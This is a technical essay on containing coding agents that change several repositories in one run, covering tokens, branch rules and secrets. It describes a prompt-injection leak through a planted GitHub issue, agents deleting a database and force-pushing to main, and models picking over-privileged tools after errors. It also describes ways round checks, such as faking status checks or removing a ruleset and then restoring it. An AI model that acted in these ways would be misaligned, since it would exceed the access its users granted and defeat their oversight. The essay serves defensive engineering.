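# Blast-radius limits for coding agents that change several repositories in one run

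## How one agent run changes several repositories, and what can go wrong

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads code, edits it, runs commands and tests, and chooses its next step from the results. Some agents can now do this in several codebases during one run. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from the first instruction to the last action, including the work of any sub-agents it starts. Companies often split their software across many codebases, so even a small change may need edits in several or even dozens of them. An agent that makes all the edits together saves a lot of dull work, but it can also make the same mistake in every codebase, so engineers limit what a single run can affect.

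A repository is a version-controlled store of code with its own history, permissions and settings, usually on a hosting service such as GitHub or GitLab. Developers usually work on a feature branch, a separate line of changes that affects the main code only when someone merges it. They open a pull request to propose the merge, colleagues review the change there, and continuous integration (CI) runs automated builds and tests. Hosting services can also enforce branch protection rules, which set who may change a branch and which reviews and checks are required first. A program accesses repositories with a token, a credential that gives it stated permissions on a set of them.

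### A field to rename

A hypothetical company has four repositories. One holds a shared client library, which other programs use to fetch customer records. The other three hold the checkout, billing and reports services, which all use the library. The company wants to rename the `customer_id` field in every customer record to `account_id`.

Each edit is trivial on its own. But all four repositories use the field, different teams own them, and a service that still uses the old name after the library has removed it will fail.

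### One run from start to finish

Cloud agents from Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, would handle the rename roughly as follows. A developer sets up an environment, which is a saved machine configuration that names the four repositories and supplies the dependencies, secrets and network access the agent needs. When the task starts, Cursor puts a copy (a clone) of each selected repository on one isolated virtual machine, as Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup* describes. The agent searches the clones for `customer_id`, reads the code around each use and edits it. Then it runs tests. Because all four clones are together, it can test checkout against the edited library before either change leaves the machine. According to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, the agent runs every terminal command without approval, and it has internet access unless someone restricts that access.

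The agent then changes the real repositories by pushing a separate branch to each one it edited and opening a pull request there. Pushing the branches requires read and write permission on every one of those repositories, according to Cursor's *Cloud Agents*. The pull requests are drafts, and Cursor's *Security overview* says that nothing merges until a person has reviewed it.

CI then runs separately in each repository. On some plans the agent tries to fix CI failures itself, up to 10 times per pull request according to Cursor's *Capabilities*, so the rename could lead to as many as 40 attempts across its four pull requests. The agent can also stop working and resume when a reviewer comments. People merge the pull requests, one repository at a time.

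### From scripts to multi-repository agents

Teams made changes like this long before agents existed, using scripts that made the same edit in every repository and opened the pull requests in bulk. This worked well when the edit was the same everywhere, but often it wasn't. One user in the Cursor forum thread *Multi-repository background agent mode* maintained shared infrastructure modules, and each change to a module had to be carried over to the repositories that used it. These follow-up edits took dull manual work because they required slightly more than a new version number, such as an extra import or a small adjustment.

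Agents on a developer's own machine could cross repositories almost by default. *how to reference code across repositories with coding agents* (November 2025) points out that Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code could read and write anywhere on the file system through ordinary shell commands. The guide also warns that an agent can easily change files in the wrong repository by accident.

Cloud agents were stricter. In the forum thread *Cloud Agents + Multiple Repositories (non-monorepo setup)*, the user prasad_subrahmanya had to pick a single repository for each agent, even though Cursor's GitHub connection covered all of them. Cursor's staff confirmed the limit and said that submodules, which nest one repository inside another, would not get around it because the agent could not edit the nested code or open pull requests for it.

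Cursor removed that limit on 13 May 2026, when its *Development environments for cloud agents* announced environments that hold several repositories. The feature extended the desktop app's multi-root workspaces, which let one agent session work across several folders (*Multi-root support in Agents Window*). Whitmore, Wetterau and Bradford argued in *Development environments for your cloud agents* that an agent with one repository is of limited use because it cannot see the context that most enterprise work needs. Their example customer was Amplitude, where agents pick up problems from public Slack channels, work out which repositories each problem involves and open pull requests there.

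The release had bugs and restrictions. By June, multi-repository setup was failing on GitLab, a bug that Cursor's staff confirmed in *Can't setup a multi-repo Cloud Agent environment*, and setup from the desktop editor was not yet available to every user. In mid-August, Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), an outside log of changes to Cursor's documentation, recorded that long-running agents were not available for multi-repository environments "yet" and that choosing such an environment turned the option off. A later version of Cursor's *Cloud Agents settings* mentions neither the option nor the restriction, and directs people with long-running work to the `/goal` command. The restriction has probably been lifted, though its removal from the page is weak evidence.

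Most of the remaining restrictions concern setup. According to Cursor, a configuration file committed to a repository can define a single-repository run by itself, but for several repositories someone has to save an environment that names them. One user tried to list four extra repositories in the file instead. In *repositoryDependencies in .cursor/environment.json not cloned when launching from the Repository environment*, a Cursor staff member explained that the list only gives the agent's token access to those repositories. Scripts can then clone them, but the agent's built-in pull-request tool still works only on the primary repository and has no merge function.

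Agent runs have also grown larger. In September 2026 Cursor launched Projects, in which a coordinator agent plans a large piece of work and delegates it to up to thousands of sub-agents. Cursor had already used the system for migrations of a few hundred pull requests.

### Blast radius

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, defines blast radius as every resource or effect "that one mistake or compromise can reach before a new authorization decision is required". If an agent can bring billing into its run without asking, billing is therefore inside the radius, even if nobody had it in mind when the task began. Requiring a person's approval or a fresh credential before the agent can touch billing puts it outside.

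The list of repositories in an environment is a weaker limit than it looks, because Cursor says that cloud agents and Projects get other repositories and environments without asking the user to approve each one. Cursor does not let a run exceed the access of the person who started it, so the actual limit is closer to the set of repositories that this person can access and that an administrator has opened to Cursor. For a senior engineer, this may be most of the company's code.

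Instructions in the prompt do not change the blast radius. In spring 2026 a practitioner reported that an agent had deleted a production database in nine seconds, and that the backups were unrecoverable because the same credentials gave access to both. Telling the agent never to touch the backups would not have changed what those credentials allowed it to do. A model can misread an instruction, lose track of it, or follow a contrary one that somebody has hidden in a file, and the system that holds the data checks only whether the credential is valid. The radius therefore depends on what Jarmak calls effective capabilities: the agent's credentials, its file permissions, the networks and tools it can use, and any other service that will act for it. The last is easy to miss. For example, an agent that cannot delete a snapshot itself may still be able to assume an administrator's role that can.

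Good instructions still help by making a bad attempt less likely, though it is hard to say by how much. Jarmak cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who planted risks in 328 workspace tasks and ran 6,560 trials with various agents. Unsafe behaviour appeared in 68.0 percent of the runs, and 66.22 percent were both unsafe and complete, so completing a task is very weak evidence that the agent behaved safely. Because the risks were planted, the rate would presumably be lower in ordinary work. On containment itself, Jarmak has only incident reports and accounts of single organisations, with no controlled comparison. The claim about prompts doesn't depend on that evidence, since anyone can test it directly by logging in as the agent, trying the forbidden write and checking whether the server refuses it.

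Narrow permissions also have a drawback. One of those accounts, which covers a year of agents inside a company, found that agents with very narrow permissions made decisions from incomplete information, while broad permissions let small mistakes do large damage. Cursor argues for multi-repository environments because of the first problem.

### Why four repositories are worse than one, four times

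Four single-repository runs could also carry out the rename. Putting the work into one run changes four things.

An agent needs access to every repository it changes, so the rename run can write to all four at once, while an agent that works only on reports needs access only to reports. In Cursor's environments, a secret set for the environment also applies to every repository in it. If billing's tests need a key to a payment system, the agent holds that key while it reads code in reports. This shared access matters for prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows someone else's instructions. An attacker who can plant such text in the least guarded of the four repositories can use the run's access to the best guarded one. In a setup like Amplitude's, where the work begins with messages in an open Slack channel, the attacker could also plant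 the text there.

Each pull request in the rename is correct only if the others are merged too. The reviewer in billing sees a few changed lines that look fine, but they are correct only if another team merges its change to the library. Billing's own CI may also miss the problem, because it normally tests against the last published version of the library, not the one waiting for review.

Merges across repositories are not atomic, so some can go through while others do not. Each repository has its own history, so the rename takes four separate merges, and between the first and the last the company runs a mixture of old and new code. The user who had listed extra repositories in a configuration file had a mild form of this problem. The agent had fixed code in two repositories. In one it had opened a draft pull request, and in the other it had pushed a branch but could not open a pull request.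 When the user told it to merge everything, it could not, which left the user with a partly finished change and a list of steps to complete by hand.

Finally, an agent can repeat one wrong instruction in every repository. Suppose billing also uses `customer_id` for the number that an outside payment company assigns to each customer. "Rename every `customer_id`" is then a bad instruction. A developer making the changes by hand over a week might notice the problem at the second or third repository, but the agent can get through all of them in one sitting. Reviewers are also a weaker safeguard than usual here. Jarmak warns that a stream of nearly identical requests trains people to approve by reflex. The mistake would be a nuisance to fix in four repositories, but could take weeks to clean up across a few hundred pull requests.

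### The harms and the controls

Draft pull requests catch some of these problems because a person still has to merge them, but they don't prevent harm during the run, such as a copied secret or a call to a live service. In *Cursor Cloud + User not able to see the repos*, Cursor's staff told gabe_policyme that people who start cloud agents need write access, and recommended branch protection to control what those people can merge. This was only a partial answer, because branch protection doesn't prevent harm during the run either.

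Some failures don't require a mistake by the model. Jarmak describes an agent process that opens a pull request and dies before recording it. With no record that the work was finished, the scheduler starts a replacement, which opens a second pull request for the same change.

No single control covers all of these dangers. A repository list limits which repositories an agent can reach, but it cannot stop a bad edit inside a repository that belongs on the list. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* describes one such setting, which applies to access through GitHub's tools. For the rename, the dangers and their controls are as follows.

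| What could go wrong in the rename | Control |
|---|---|
| The agent edits a fifth repository that has nothing to do with the task | Repository lists and narrow tokens |
| Planted text in reports makes the agent send code or keys to an outside server | Separate credentials for reading and writing; network restrictions |
| The agent changes billing's main code directly | Write access to feature branches only; branch protection |
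| The agent weakens a test or a CI setting so that its change passes | Protected files |
| A bad write reaches a real repository before anyone has checked it | Staging |
| The agent gets stuck in a loop, or opens dozens of pull requests | Step budgets and output caps |
| Checkout and the library each pass their own tests but fail together | Tests and review across repositories |
| The library drops the old name while reports still uses it | Merge order |
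| The same misreading goes into every service | Waves, in which one batch of repositories must succeed before the next starts |
| A replacement run repeats work that a crashed run had already done | A lasting record of each run's actions |
| The faulty rename is already in the main code | Reverts and other recovery steps |

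## Limiting which repositories a run can read and write

The rename needs four repositories, but suppose the developer who starts the run can reach 300. The other 296 are safe only if something outside the model keeps the agent out of them. The token is the first candidate, because the hosting server checks it on every write and every request for private data.

### What each kind of token opens

GitHub has two kinds of personal access token, which a program uses in place of the owner's password. The older kind, the classic token, covers every repository its owner can reach in any organisation, plus the owner's personal ones, according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*. The owner can restrict it only by broad scopes, not by repository. The `repo` scope gives access to all data in those private repositories with no end date, as GitHub (2022) explained when it introduced a replacement.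 A rename run with this token could read and change all 300 repositories. It could also write to strangers' public repositories, and so publish stolen code there.

An agent needs very little of the access that a classic GitHub token gives it. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) counted the tools a coding assistant gets when it connects to GitHub with such a token through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving tools to agents. It gets about 40, 16 of which can write, but needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one repository.

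The newer fine-grained token belongs to a single user or organisation and can be limited to specific repositories. Its owner sets each of more than 50 permissions to no access, read, or read and write, and the organisation can require approval first. For the rename, the developer would select the four repositories and grant write access to code and pull requests. The same permissions apply to all four, so a run that should edit checkout but only read reports needs two tokens. The token can also read every public repository on GitHub, including those not selected, which matters for prompt injection, discussed later.

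A fine-grained token cannot cover several organisations or call GitHub's Checks API, which programs use to report and read CI results, so some teams still use classic tokens. Each person can create only 50 fine-grained tokens, which discourages making a new one for every task.

For automation, GitHub recommends a GitHub App, a program with its own identity that an organisation installs on all or some of its repositories. The app requests tokens as needed, and each expires after an hour. A request can name up to 500 repositories and reduce the token's permissions. If a request names no repositories, the token covers every repository the app is installed on, according to AprovanLabs' *POST /app/installations/{installation_id}/access_tokens*, a copy of GitHub's interface documentation.

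| Credential in the rename run | Private repositories it could read | Repositories it could change | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic token with `repo` scope | All 300 | All 300, and some writes to strangers' public repositories | Unlimited unless the owner sets a date |
| Fine-grained token naming the four | The four | The four | The owner chooses, within the organisation's policy |
| App token naming the four | The four | The four | One hour |
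| App token naming none | Every repository with the app installed | The same | One hour |

A one-hour expiry leaves little time for a thief who finds the token in an old log, but an agent can push to four repositories in minutes. During the run, the repository list and the permissions provide nearly all the protection.

### How many repositories each product allows

Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's hosted coding agent, has the tightest limit. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* says the agent can access only the repository where it is working. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that it opens exactly one pull request per task, so the rename would take four tasks. The same page says MCP can broaden what the agent reads, so the one-repository limit is firm for edits but only a default for reading.

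According to GitHub, Copilot cloud agent is off by default for business and enterprise subscribers, and an organisation's administrators can allow it in all, none or selected repositories (GitHub's *Manage Copilot coding agent repository access via the API*). This setting limits where people can start the agent, but it does not expand which repositories a single run can access.

Cursor lets one run edit a whole group of repositories, and the run is not strictly confined to that group. Its Protected Git Scopes feature lets a company ensure that only its own teams can start cloud agents on its repositories. This blocks outside accounts but does not narrow what an employee's run can reach.

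Claude Code on a developer's own machine has no comparable limit on local clones, and if the machine holds a classic token, the agent can probably use that too. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's autonomy depends on how people use it. The same agent might need approval for every set of edits on a laptop but work unattended in the cloud, where its mistakes can reach shared systems before anyone looks at them.

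### Repository settings in GitHub Agentic Workflows

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the team sets the number of repositories itself. The system has been in public preview since June 2026 and runs agents inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. A workflow file contains settings and plain-language instructions for the agent. In GitHub's examples, the agent has only read permissions. To open a pull request, it requests a safe output, which is a write that a separate job checks and carries out with its own permissions.

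By default, a safe output goes to the repository where the workflow runs. The `target-repo` setting sends it to a different one, and `allowed-repos` lists additional repositories, from which the agent picks one in each request. The target stays writable even if it is not on the list. Setting `target-repo: "*"` lets the agent name any repository. GitHub suggests this for workflows whose author can't know the destination in advance, such as one that sorts issues into the right repositories.

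Reads have a separate setting with nearly the same name, `tools.github.allowed-repos`, and its default is the opposite of the write setting's. If the author leaves it out, the agent can use GitHub's tools to read every repository the token covers. Without an extra token, the tools reach only the current repository and public ones. Work across private repositories requires an extra token, which also lets the agent read any other private repositories that token covers unless the author restricts reads.

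For the rename, with the library as the main target, the two limits would look like this:

```yaml
tools:
  github:
    allowed-repos:
      - "acme/client-library"
      - "acme/checkout"
      - "acme/billing"
      - "acme/reports"
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    target-repo: "acme/client-library"
    allowed-repos: ["acme/checkout", "acme/billing", "acme/reports"]
```

The read list also accepts patterns such as `acme/api-*`. Patterns save typing, but they also include any repository created later whose name matches. Neither list applies to the clones on the agent's machine, which come from a `checkout` setting that can use a different token.

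### Orchestrators and workers

For changes across tens or hundreds of repositories, GitHub's *CentralRepoOps* recommends using an orchestrator workflow to select the repositories and start a separate worker workflow for each one. Its example rolls out Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing dependency updates. Every Monday the orchestrator looks for repositories without a Dependabot configuration, ranks them from simplest to most complex and starts up to five workers. Each worker receives one repository name, clones that repository, writes a suitable configuration and may request one pull request and one issue there.

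This division is sensible because the orchestrator reads widely but cannot edit code, and a worker confused by something in the reports repository can request changes only to that repository.

The tokens have a much broader scope than the workflows. In the version from the end of May 2026, the instructions tell the reader to create three tokens: one for reading across the organisation, one for cloning the target, and one for creating pull requests and issues. They suggest giving each token access to "All repositories", with a list of specific repositories as the alternative. The cloning token also gets permission to write code, although cloning only requires reading it.

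If a team takes the first suggestion, its credentials cover the whole organisation, and only a text field called `target_repo` restricts each worker to its repository. The field accepts any string. In a scheduled run, its value comes from the orchestrator, a language model that has just read files from many repositories.

Suppose the agent specifies the payroll repository instead of reports, because it misread a list or because someone planted an instruction in a README file. The worker clones payroll, edits it and opens a pull request there. Every step succeeds because the tokens are valid for payroll too. If they had been valid only for the repositories in the rollout, the clone would have failed with an error.

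The immediate damage in GitHub's example would be at most five unwanted pull requests and five issues per orchestrator run, which people can close. It would be far worse if the agent or a compromised build step obtained the cloning token, because whoever had it could bypass the `target_repo` field and push code to any repository in the organisation where branch protection did not stop them.

The worker's file in the example also refers to a secret named `GH_AW_CROSS_REPO_PAT`, while the instructions create one named `REPO_SAFE_OUTPUTS_TOKEN`. Anyone who copies the example has to fix the mismatch, and using an existing token with broad access would clear the error. GitHub also shows how a target repository can request a rollout by calling the orchestrator. In that version, the calling repository supplies the organisation-wide read token from its own secrets, so anyone who can edit workflows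 in the least guarded repository could probably read all the others.

GitHub's *MultiRepoOps* gives better advice than the worked example. It recommends using GitHub Apps rather than personal tokens and limiting each token's scope to the target repositories. A worker could then request a one-hour token for its single target. This would not catch the payroll mistake by itself, because the request would take the repository name from the same wrong field. The company also has to install the app only on the repositories in the rollout. An installation token cannot cover more than the installation does, so GitHub's server would reject the mistaken request for payroll.

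### Why reading is part of the blast radius

A worker that can read every repository but write to only one can still leak private content into that one. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), by two researchers at the security company Invariant Labs, demonstrates this with a test account that has one public repository, a Pacman game, and several private ones. Anyone can open an issue in a public repository, so the researchers opened one there. In it, they complained that the project's author deserved more recognition and asked for a chapter about the author, based on the README files of all the author's repositories.

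The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, connected to the account through GitHub's MCP server, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue and followed its instructions to read the private repositories. It then disclosed the name of a private project and the user's salary and plan to move to South America in a pull request it opened in the public Pacman repository.

The researchers ran this demonstration on their own repositories, and newer models may well ignore that particular issue, but the token would still permit everything the agent did. No tool malfunctioned, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching its server. Claude Desktop, the app in the demonstration, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but many people switch to "Always Allow". Those who keep the prompts on may not read them closely. Parkinson and colleagues cite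 one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts.

The blast radius therefore includes the repositories a run can read, as well as those it can change. Read access is in one respect worse than write access, because the company can revert a bad edit but cannot take back code that a stranger has already copied.

The rename could have the same problem if the company publishes its client library as open source. Outsiders can then open issues in the library's repository, and an agent that reads those issues and can also read the billing repository might paste billing code into the library's pull request. Cutting off the agent's internet access would not prevent this, because the pull request itself would expose the code.

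In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Meta turned a similar idea into a rule, the Agents Rule of Two, in October 2025. As Parkinson and colleagues apply it, a single session must never combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that reaches outside or changes something. They also treat each property as lasting for the whole session. An agent that has read billing data counts as having sensitive data until its context is gone, even if its access has ended, because it can still repeat what it read.

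The rule is hard for coding agents to meet because nearly all of them change something, which gives them the third property, and a run on private code also has sensitive data. The rename run would therefore have to exclude untrusted text, including web pages and outsiders' issues and comments. That is feasible for a rename, though text hidden in a third-party package could still get in. An agent whose job is to fix bugs that outsiders report cannot exclude such text.

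GitHub's Dependabot worker can break the rule. It reads the target's files, and the orchestrator's instructions allow the target to be a public repository, where an outside contributor may have planted malicious content. The worker's GitHub tools can also read every private repository, because they use the organisation-wide read token and the example sets no `allowed-repos` for reads. Finally, the worker can request a pull request in the public target. Only the model's judgement and the checks on safe outputs would then prevent a repeat of the Pacman leak. The worker already has a clone of its target, so a much narrower read token would barely limit its work.

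Invariant Labs proposed a stricter remedy that limits each session to one repository. Their sample policy blocks a tool call if an earlier call in the session went to a different repository. This would have stopped the leak, but it would also rule out multi-repository runs. As Parkinson and colleagues observe, a token that could only read the Pacman repository would have stopped the leak too. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that might involve another repository. They propose letting agents acquire extra access temporarily, at a price.

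### Secrets and network access

Companies can also divide up secrets and network access. Since May 2026, Cursor has let teams set both for each environment, so a secret from one environment is unavailable in the others and each environment has its own list of permitted internet addresses. Whitmore and colleagues describe build secrets, which exist only while the machine is being prepared and never reach the running agent. A build secret suits a password for a private package registry, which the agent doesn't need to see. An organisation using Copilot cloud agent can choose which repositories have access to each secret, according to GitHub's *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent*.

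In the rename, the company could give billing its own environment, with the payment key and a short list of allowed addresses, and put the other three repositories in another. An agent that followed instructions planted in reports would then have no access to the key. But no single agent could test billing against the edited library before pushing, which was much of the reason for using one run.

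Dividing secrets within one machine is less reliable. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, found that GitHub's CI service wrote a workflow's secrets to a file on the machine that every step could read, including steps not meant to have them. GitHub replied that this was intentional at the time and that it planned to restrict access. Whether or not it has, an agent that can run any terminal command is well placed to find such files.

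A list of permitted addresses also has a gap. It has to include GitHub if agents fetch code or open pull requests there, so it doesn't block the route used in the Pacman leak.

### How common excess access is

The best-known measurement of excess access comes from the same study of GitHub's CI service. Koishybayev and colleagues examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories. They classed 99.8 percent of the workflows as over-privileged because these could write to their repository, while the researchers judged that most only needed to read it.

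The number is less serious than it sounds because the study mostly measured GitHub's default, which gave every workflow write access unless its author set a `permissions` field. Only about 900 workflows had one, which is good evidence that people rarely change a default. The sample also came from repositories where automation had left visible traces, such as pushes, and some of those workflows presumably did need to write.

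GitHub (2023) later made read-only the default, but existing organisations kept their old setting, and new repositories in those organisations inherit it. Huang and Lin, in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, followed 18,938 workflows in popular, active projects and found that the share with no declared permissions fell from 84.7 percent in 2022 to 74.9 percent in 2024. This slow improvement is a reason to worry about a set-up guide whose first suggestion is "All repositories".

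Excess access does less harm if agents choose not to use it. Jha and colleagues surveyed 142 studies and found that most proposed defences rely on the model's judgement. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested that judgement in 11 models across 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools capable of completing the task, three with modest privileges and three with more than the task required. The lower-privilege tools sometimes failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted how often a model used a higher-privilege tool within five turns, before trying all three lower-privilege ones.

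Six of the 11 models chose tools with more privileges than they needed in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The small model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 stayed below 10 percent. Models chose powerful tools much more often after errors. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one modest tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Failed builds and lost connections are routine in coding work, so this pattern is a bad sign for long runs. Ordinary safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. It made one Qwen model far less likely to carry out harmful requests, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent.

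For repository access, the results are more reassuring than the headline result. The study's closest category is scope expansion, where a tool affects more users, resources or systems than the task requires. This was the rarest type for most models, at 2 percent for GPT-5.2 and 1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models more often bypassed a safety check or used administrator rights.

A simple way to improve these choices is to tell the model how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not have this effect. On most models, though, labels alone mainly delayed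 the use of the powerful tool until each less powerful tool had failed once, even though retrying one of those would have worked. Labels combined with an instruction to use the least privilege did better. In the best case, the share of tasks that a model finished without any powerful tool rose from 18.8 to 51.1 percent, but almost half of the scenarios still ended with an unfinished task or unnecessary use of a powerful tool.

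## Limiting where a run can write inside a repository: feature branches, branch protection and protected files

The rename run has to write to billing, so a repository list can't keep it out. A token that can write to a repository's code can normally write to all its branches, including the main one. The agent needs to write to only one new branch in each of the four repositories, and to change only the files on that branch that use the field. Rules on the hosting server can restrict it to roughly those branches and files.

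### What the server checks on a push

A push sends new commits, which are saved sets of changes, and asks the server to move a named branch to the latest one. Suppose the agent has edited billing and pushes to a new branch called `rename-customer-id`. GitHub checks several things before it accepts the push, not necessarily in this order:

1. The token must be valid and carry write permission on billing's code.
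2. The changed files must not break a push rule. These rules apply to every branch and can refuse particular paths, file types or sizes.
3. GitHub collects the branch rules whose name pattern matches `rename-customer-id`. Where several of them set the same requirement differently, the strictest version applies, according to GitHub's *About rulesets*.
4. Some of those rules may exempt the account behind the token.
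5. The remaining rules may forbid creating or deleting the branch, overwriting its history, adding unsigned commits, or changing it without a pull request.

If no rule covers the new branch, the push succeeds. If the agent pushes to `main` instead, and the billing repository requires reviewed pull requests there, GitHub rejects the push with an error. A merge also changes `main`, so GitHub applies the rules again when someone merges the pull request.

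### Copilot cloud agent's branch rules

Copilot cloud agent cannot push to the main branch even in a repository with no rules. GitHub lets it push to one branch per task, normally a new one whose name starts with `copilot/`. The agent cannot run `git push` or other Git commands directly and can make only simple pushes.

If someone mentions `@copilot` on an existing pull request, the agent pushes to that request's branch. In October 2025, Copilot still opened a second pull request on top of the first, so the developer's branch stayed unchanged until the developer accepted the changes (GitHub, 2025). Pushing directly saves a merge, but a bad commit now goes straight onto the developer's branch.

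Copilot opens its pull requests as drafts and cannot mark them as ready for review, approve them or merge them. Only people with write access can start the agent, and comments from anyone else never reach it.

The person who asked Copilot for a change cannot approve it either. Otherwise, one developer could request a change and approve it, meeting a one-approval requirement without a second person reading the code. GitHub applies the same rule to automations, which start the agent on a schedule or after an event, by treating the pull request as the work of whoever created the automation. Teams that run other agents under a bot account should check for this loophole. GitHub can require approval from someone other than the last person to push, but that doesn't close the loophole when the bot pushed the change.

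According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the requester's approval of Copilot's pull request doesn't count toward the approvals a repository requires. If the repository requires none, the requester can presumably merge the pull request without anyone else's approval.

### Branch rules in other products

Anthropic has loosened the branch rule for Claude Code's cloud sessions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* described a proxy between the agent's machine and GitHub, which checked that each push went only to the configured branch. The current proxy still keeps the real GitHub credential off the agent's machine and stops a session from deleting branches or pushing tags, but it leaves the choice of branch to GitHub's own rules. A cloud session can now push to `main` in a repository without branch rules, so teams that relied on the old restriction have to set their own branch rules.

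GitHub Agentic Workflows left public preview on 28 October 2026, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*. The tool normally gives the agent no way to push. Instead, the job that carries out its safe outputs puts the changes on a new branch. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the workflow's author sets the branch that the pull request will merge into, and the agent can choose a different one only from a list in `allowed-base-branches`. Pull requests are drafts unless the author decides otherwise, and the agent cannot change that.

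Some settings let the agent change more of the repository. With `push-to-pull-request-branch` and `target: "*"`, it can add commits to any open pull request unless the workflow requires a certain label or title prefix. GitHub's compiler warns if this restriction is missing. Another setting, `recreate-ref`, is off by default. It lets the job delete and replace an existing branch of the same name, which could destroy a colleague's unmerged work.

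In NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, a proxy lets the agent read from GitHub but blocks every write until someone changes the policy. In the example log, the proxy blocks an attempt to create a single file, `hello_world.py`, through GitHub's API.

### Instructions and command filters

On a developer's own machine, an agent often pushes with the developer's credentials, and the only branch limit may be a sentence in its instructions. *Prevent Claude Code Force-Push to Main* describes an unattended Claude Code session that force-pushed to `main` at 3 am, overwriting the branch's history. The team discovered this the next morning. According to the guide, Claude Code follows a written "never push to main" rule until a long session fills the model's context and the tool condenses the earlier text, losing the rule. The guide claims that this happens "reliably" but gives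 no measurements, so it is weak evidence of how often the rule is lost. The mechanism is plausible, since Anthropic confirms that Claude Code replaces earlier messages with a summary in long sessions.

A command filter is better than a written instruction because it doesn't depend on the model's memory. In Claude Code, a developer can add a deny rule that makes the tool refuse `git push`. However, the rule matches the command as written, so a script that pushes under another name could get past it. In Classmethod's *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web*, a user also warned that blocking the shell command might not stop every push, because cloud sessions come with built-in GitHub tools.

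In October 2026 Anthropic reported that when its models took unintended actions on real websites, they usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. That is a good reason to enforce write limits on the server, where GitHub checks the requested change to the branch regardless of which command or tool the agent used.

### The rules that matter for agents

GitHub has two systems of branch rules. GitHub's *About protected branches* covers the older one, in which only one rule applies to a branch at a time. Rulesets are newer, and several can apply to the same branch. Both offer the rules that matter most for the rename:

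| Rule on `main` | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Require a pull request with approvals | The agent pushes the rename straight to `main`, or someone merges it without a review |
| Dismiss approvals after new commits | The agent adds code after the review, and someone merges it unread |
| Require review by code owners | Someone outside the billing team approves a change to billing's payment code |
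| Require status checks | Someone merges the rename while billing's tests are failing |
| Block force pushes | The agent overwrites the branch's history |
| Block deletion | The agent deletes the branch |

GitHub turns on the last two by default when an administrator creates a rule. The others are optional.

Dismissing old approvals matters more for agents than for people, because agents often keep working after a review. Cursor's agent can push fixes after CI fails, and Claude Code has an auto-fix mode that does the same and also responds to reviewers' comments. If old approvals weren't dismissed, an approval of the first version would also cover the agent's later changes.

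Code owners are people or teams listed as responsible for certain files. They are the most likely to catch the mistake in billing, where `customer_id` sometimes means a number assigned by an outside payment company. A reviewer from checkout would have no reason to know that. If a file has several owners, one owner's approval is enough.

A required approval no longer has to come from a person. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot code review submit approvals that count toward the required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. A new commit cancels the approval. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. A team that turns on both features should check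 whether one model's approval can satisfy the review requirement for code that another model wrote. This might be fine for documentation, but I would not extend it to billing's payment code.

Required checks prevent pull requests from merging automatically when tests fail, a problem that is easy to miss. GitHub documents a recipe for automatically merging Dependabot's updates, and recommends requiring status checks alongside it. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI Agent Governance*, tested the recipe in a throwaway repository with one check that always failed. With no check marked as required, the recipe's merge command merged the pull request two seconds later. After he added a ruleset requiring the check, the command waited and did not merge. The test involved only two pull requests, but the results match what the command's source code implies. A failing test in billing would therefore not stop such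 a command unless somebody had made that test required.

According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, anyone with write permission can set the result of any status check, so an agent with a suitable token could mark billing's required tests as passed. An administrator can prevent this by accepting results only from a particular GitHub App. The agent might still change the CI configuration on its branch to skip the test job, and GitHub accepts a skipped check as meeting the requirement, so the configuration files need protection too.

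### Accounts that escape the rules

By default, GitHub's older branch protection rules do not apply to repository administrators. Many agents act with the access of the person who started them, so an administrator's agent may be able to push straight to `main` where a colleague's agent could not. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's cloud sessions, a rule does not block a push if the connected GitHub access can bypass that rule.

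An administrator can also edit or delete the repository's rulesets. If the agent's token includes that right, the agent could remove a rule that blocks its push, make the push, and then restore the rule.

The remedy is to give the agent its own account with ordinary write access and to turn on branch protection for administrators too. Developers who run agents on their own machines may find a second account annoying, but without it they must rely on the agent never using its extra rights.

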